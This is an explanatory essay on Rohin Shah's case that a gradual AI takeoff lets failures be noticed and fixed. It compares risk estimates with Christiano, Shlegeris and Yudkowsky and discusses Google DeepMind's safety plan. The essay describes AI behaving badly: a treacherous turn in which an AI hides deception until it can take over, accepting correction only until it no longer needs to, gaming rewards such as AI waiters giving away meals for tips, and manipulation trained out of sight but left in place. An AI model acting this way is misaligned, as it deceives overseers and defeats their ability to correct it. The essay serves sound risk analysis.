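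But the purpose makes a practical difference. Nate Soares of MIRI listed three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible, it might be pursuing what it judges to be good, or it might have some other goal and calculate that resisting would get it shut down. All three would look much the same from outside. An AI that accepts correction only to learn what is good will stop accepting it once it believes it has learned enough, which is fine if it has learned correctly and disastrous if it hasn't.

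### What their risk estimates measure

In 2019 Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut that loss to 5%. In April 2020 Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or something comparably permanent) at 5%, or 10% if people who focus on the long-term future did nothing about it. He first called the 5% unconditional, then added that it assumed a gradual takeoff, a condition he kept forgetting to mention.

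The numbers match but measure different things, because Christiano's includes partial losses. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), he described a future that compromises between human flourishing and an AI's goal of making paperclips, on terms that may not favour humans. A 20% chance of losing half the future's value this way would count as a 10% loss.

His figure also gives more weight to worlds in which more is at stake. Christiano argued that few things can each cut the expected value of the future by 10%, because many such cuts would leave almost none. A hundred would leave about 1/38,000. A commenter on Shah's newsletter objected that the worlds holding most of the expected value may not be the likely ones. Someone falling from a 90-storey building will probably die, even though most of the expected value lies in worlds where a net happens to be waiting.

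The probability of an AI catastrophe can be very different from the share of expected value lost to AI. Suppose half of all possible worlds are robust and face a 10% risk of AI catastrophe. The other half face a 50% risk, but they are so fragile that they have almost no expected value even without AI. AI then reduces expected value by about 10%, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is 30%. So Shah and Christiano may not have been equally worried, even though their numbers match. The numbers also predate ChatGPT and shouldn't be treated as current forecasts.

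Shlegeris shows more clearly that people can agree on takeoff and still disagree about the risk. In 2020 he gave gradual takeoff a 70% chance but put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%. Even if he expected every fast takeoff to end in catastrophe, he would have to expect about 29% of gradual ones to do so too, nearly six times Shah's figure. Yet he was slightly more hopeful than Shah about the technical problem, giving a 30% chance that researchers would find ways to make AI safe at little extra cost by the time it mattered. They differed mainly over how well people would cooperate and how much reason companies would have to make their AI safe.

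## How does continuity support the hope that problems will be noticed and fixed?

In 2020 Shah gave an example of the kind of failure he expects to see long before a catastrophe. In his example, a developer trains AI waiters to earn tips, and they start giving away free meals because customers tip well in return. The waiters passed the developer's internal checks, so people notice the problem only once the waiters are at work. Restaurants lose some money, everyone is appalled, and the developer has to do better.

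Shah's hope depends on four things: weaker systems fail first, in ways that people survive; people notice the failures; they fix the cause; and the fix still works on much stronger systems. In the waiter example, fixing the cause means correcting the waiter's pursuit of tips, which isn't what the restaurant wanted, and not merely forbidding free meals. Continuity mainly supports the first condition, because if capabilities rise gradually, there should be a period when AI can do noticeable harm but not irreparable harm.

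### How much the estimate depends on continuity

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction, even without extra effort from longtermists (people who prioritize the long-term future). He imagined that the AI safety field vanished, but that its past work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. The estimate was extremely rough, did not factor in other researchers' opinions, and covered only the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals against people.

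Shah was far more pessimistic about a sudden jump. If the best AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, or more. He was even less sure of this number than of his others because he didn't know what such a world would look like. In the gradual case, an AI with twice human ability is followed by one with three times, then four times. People who have learned to supervise the first system next have to supervise one that is 1.5 times as capable. In the leap that worried him, to 10,000 times human ability, the next system would be 5,000 times as capable as the one they had learned to supervise.

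The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the 90% is conditional on a gradual takeoff. If a jump brings a 70% risk and the total risk is 10%, the chance of a jump is at most about 14%, even if gradual takeoffs are perfectly safe. Yet in 2020 Shah gave a jump a 20% chance if AGI was three to five decades away. He also said that year that his risk estimate was conditional on a gradual takeoff. Including jumps raises a 10% risk to 13% if the chance of a jump is 5%, and to 22% if it is 20%.

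Even a 10% risk requires people to do very well. Shah guessed in 2020 that there was maybe a 30% chance that the first thing developers tried would just work. For the total risk to be 10%, people would then have to notice and fix the problem in six out of seven of the remaining cases. If noticing the problem, fixing its cause and carrying the fix over to stronger systems were independent, each would have to succeed about 95% of the time. They probably aren't independent, and Shah didn't calculate his estimate this way, but the calculation gives some idea of how much he expects of people.

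A jump would undermine his other reasons for hope. He expects AI to become easier to understand as it improves, because an AI ten times as capable as a human will probably still use concepts that humans use. For example, researchers might find the part of a network that recognises when one person is deceiving another. They could then ask these AI systems for help with stronger ones. Shah wrote in his newsletter that if there is a jump, this argument is "quite weak", as are his arguments that people will fix problems and that developers won't race recklessly.

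### Would people notice?

A treacherous turn is the obvious way for a dangerous AI to get through the survivable period without a visible failure. Shah told AI Impacts that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, because they would switch off an AI that hadn't planned for their interference. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people before then. He expects weaker systems to try deception earlier and, like children, to do it badly.

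His interviewer, Asya Bergal, asked whether developers might see such a failure but misread it, for instance as the AI just encountering an unfamiliar situation. Shah thought someone would investigate an AI that had deliberately hidden information, but he admitted he had no particular argument against Bergal's scenario.

AI systems are likely to make clumsy early attempts at deception if they start trying before they can judge their chances. But an AI that knows it would be caught has a reason not to try. By 2025 Shah was allowing for this, telling 80,000 Hours that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, so safety methods have to keep working as AI becomes strong enough to take over. He still thought researchers could make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing work that people struggle to check.

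People may also disagree about whether a failure is a warning at all. Models already cheat on tasks, and some have schemed in experiments. In the same interview, Shah said that most of these cases don't much resemble a competent AI with ambitious goals of its own. He expects developers to train models on tasks lasting a month at most, which would naturally produce a model that grabs reward over that period rather than one that plans to take over the world. Other cases looked to him like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. He may be right about these cases, but early failures help only if people recognise the ones that matter.

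Shah also thought a catastrophe could happen without deception. People might hand over more and more of the economy to AI because it does the work better, until they have little control over it. Continuity doesn't help in this case, and may even make the loss of control harder to notice.

There is some evidence that concern rises with capability. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they all named an improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. But these were AI researchers at one company, and becoming worried about AI in general is easier than spotting a particular fault.

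### Fixing causes or hiding symptoms

Shah's biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was over takeoff, but he thought they probably also disagreed about whether AI researchers would settle for band-aid fixes, which hide a fault without removing its cause. He expected researchers to do better than that, and cited their work on fairness. Once someone noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah agreed with that decision because he thought the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers will work on a fault once they notice it, but it doesn't show that they will fix it, since Shah wrote that nobody thinks the fairness problem is solved.

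A reader of Shah's newsletter offered a less encouraging example. Researchers had adopted a method of generating images that made very convincing pictures but left out whole kinds of image. The reader said they took a while to recognise the flaw, and most of their attempts to deal with it were hacks. Shah replied that researchers put up with hacks when the results don't immediately matter, and that a case where a hack caused real damage would be much more compelling. He thinks people's response depends on how bad a problem would be and how strong the evidence for it is. Catastrophic misalignment would be extremely bad, and he expects the evidence to grow if the danger is real.

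Shah also relies on developers' interest in their own survival. A country may gain from being able to destroy its enemy, but a company gains nothing from an AI that kills everyone. Suppose racing raises a company's chance of coming first by ten percentage points and the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If its leaders value coming first a twentieth as much as staying alive, the better chance of winning is worth only half a point of extinction risk to them, so they have reason not to race. But leaders who think racing adds only a tenth of a point to the risk will race. Shah accepted that he would be more worried if people still disagreed about the danger when powerful AI arrived, or if a small lead brought a decisive advantage.

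Buck Shlegeris objected in 2020 that misaligned AI could persist because something else would always be more urgent. This could happen even if no one is reckless. As an example, he said he gives nearly every Uber driver five stars, so Uber learns little about which drivers he prefers, and it doesn't try very hard to fix this. He also imagined a city government buying planning advice from an AI. If officials can't tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good, a developer who pays for better alignment may lose the sale.

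Shah replied that developers would invest more in alignment as AI took on more important work, and that regulation could force everyone to be safe, as it may have done with cars and aeroplanes. Shlegeris thought that countries without such rules would gain an enormous advantage. Shah offered biosecurity as an example of a high-stakes problem that the world handles reasonably well, but Shlegeris said that if the world handled AI as well as biosecurity, there was no way we would be okay. Shah later explained that he found the lack of any catastrophic accident surprising and worth learning from, but didn't think biosecurity was good enough. He was assuming that COVID-19 had a natural origin, and said that his view would change significantly if it had come from a laboratory accident.

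Shlegeris's argument is strongest for faults that customers can't see. A restaurant will find the free meals in its accounts, but a city may never discover that its planning advice was subtly bad. Shah expects engineers to know about such faults even when customers don't, but this knowledge helps only if their employers let them spend time on repairs.

### Do fixes carry over to stronger systems?

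Shlegeris also doubted that tests on weak systems reveal much about strong ones. He imagined one AI as capable as a dog, another as capable as a human, and a third as capable as a thousand copies of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Some methods for controlling dogs don't work on people. A gradual takeoff gives researchers more time with each kind of AI, but a method that passes tests on one may still fail on the next.

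Shah valued such tests highly and thought that even a dog-level AI would already have the motivation problems that worry people. Shlegeris replied that he was talking about testing solutions, and that some problems appear only in AI at or above human level, though he didn't consider this point especially important. He expected people to coordinate badly, and mainly for that reason thought the risk would remain very high even in a gradual takeoff, unless researchers found ways to align AI at little extra cost.

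Continuity provides part of an answer. In a gradual takeoff there are many systems between the dog and the human, so a fix only has to keep working on a slightly more capable system before researchers can test it again. But they can't safely test the step from an AI that is too weak to take over to one that is strong enough. The second AI may be only slightly more capable, but if the fix fails on it, researchers may not get another try.

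Yudkowsky's objection applies even if everyone notices the danger. In his 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI at DeepMind visibly starts trying to manipulate people. Its developers recognize the warning sign but have no real fix. They can train the AI until the manipulation is no longer visible, but this leaves the cause in place, and meanwhile AGI is getting easier for others to build. Shah conceded that if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believes, and nobody had already arranged to avoid a race, we would be in trouble.

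Shah and Yudkowsky then discussed training an AI on safe tasks, where people can judge its answers, and hoping that it behaves well on dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected the AI's planning ability to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. His view is about how hard alignment is, and continuity does little to support it. A smooth takeoff would give the developers in Yudkowsky's scenario more warnings, but the warnings would help only if a fix exists.

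Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, methods that work on today's models could stop working even without a jump in capability. Shah told 80,000 Hours that today's successes are not much evidence about future systems, because he worries about AI whose arguments people can barely follow, and current AI isn't like that. This should worry anyone who hopes to solve alignment by trial and error, since the most informative trials will come late.

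### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes "approximate continuity" as one of its five core assumptions. Like Shah's claim, this assumption is about progress relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If it holds, researchers can test their methods as AI improves and find mistakes in their beliefs that show up only at higher capability. The plan therefore doesn't have to work for arbitrarily capable AI, as long as the company can revise it in time.

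The company still needs foresight, and the less predictable progress is, the wider its safety margins must be. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind sets its warning threshold well below the capability level it considers dangerous, so that it can rely on a test of the previous model or a test from a month ago. Suppose danger starts at 100 on some scale and the threshold is 80. If models gain 10 points between tests, a model that scores 79 is followed by one that scores 89, which triggers the warning with 11 points to spare. If they gain 25 points, the next model scores 104 and is already past the danger level. During an intelligence explosion, the company would have to test far more often or set the threshold much lower.

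This works for capability, but Shah warned that a model's behaviour can become much worse from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. Developers who rely on a model behaving well therefore have to test its behaviour before each release. This limits the argument from continuity, because the failures that people are supposed to notice and fix are failures of behaviour, and Shah expects smooth progress only in capability.

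Changes can also be slow to reach a model. Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and working in many languages, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with meeting the others. The company can adjust separate filters more quickly, but filters can't solve every problem. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah's team now has more trouble putting good ideas into practice than coming up with them.

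The team also cannot block a release. Its role is advisory, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Shah had already described a related danger in Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023). He said a company might align a powerful AI with one technique when the right experts could have told it about a cheaper and better one.

All of this takes time, and continuity relative to computing power and research effort doesn't guarantee that there will be enough. Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as other AI research, since the work is similar, as long as companies devote enough computing power to it. He is less hopeful about governance, because it requires different skills and the people who work on it may not want to use AI. Governments could then fall behind just when they most need to hold companies to account. Speeding up governance is one of two things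 Shah would consider working on if he had to change careers.
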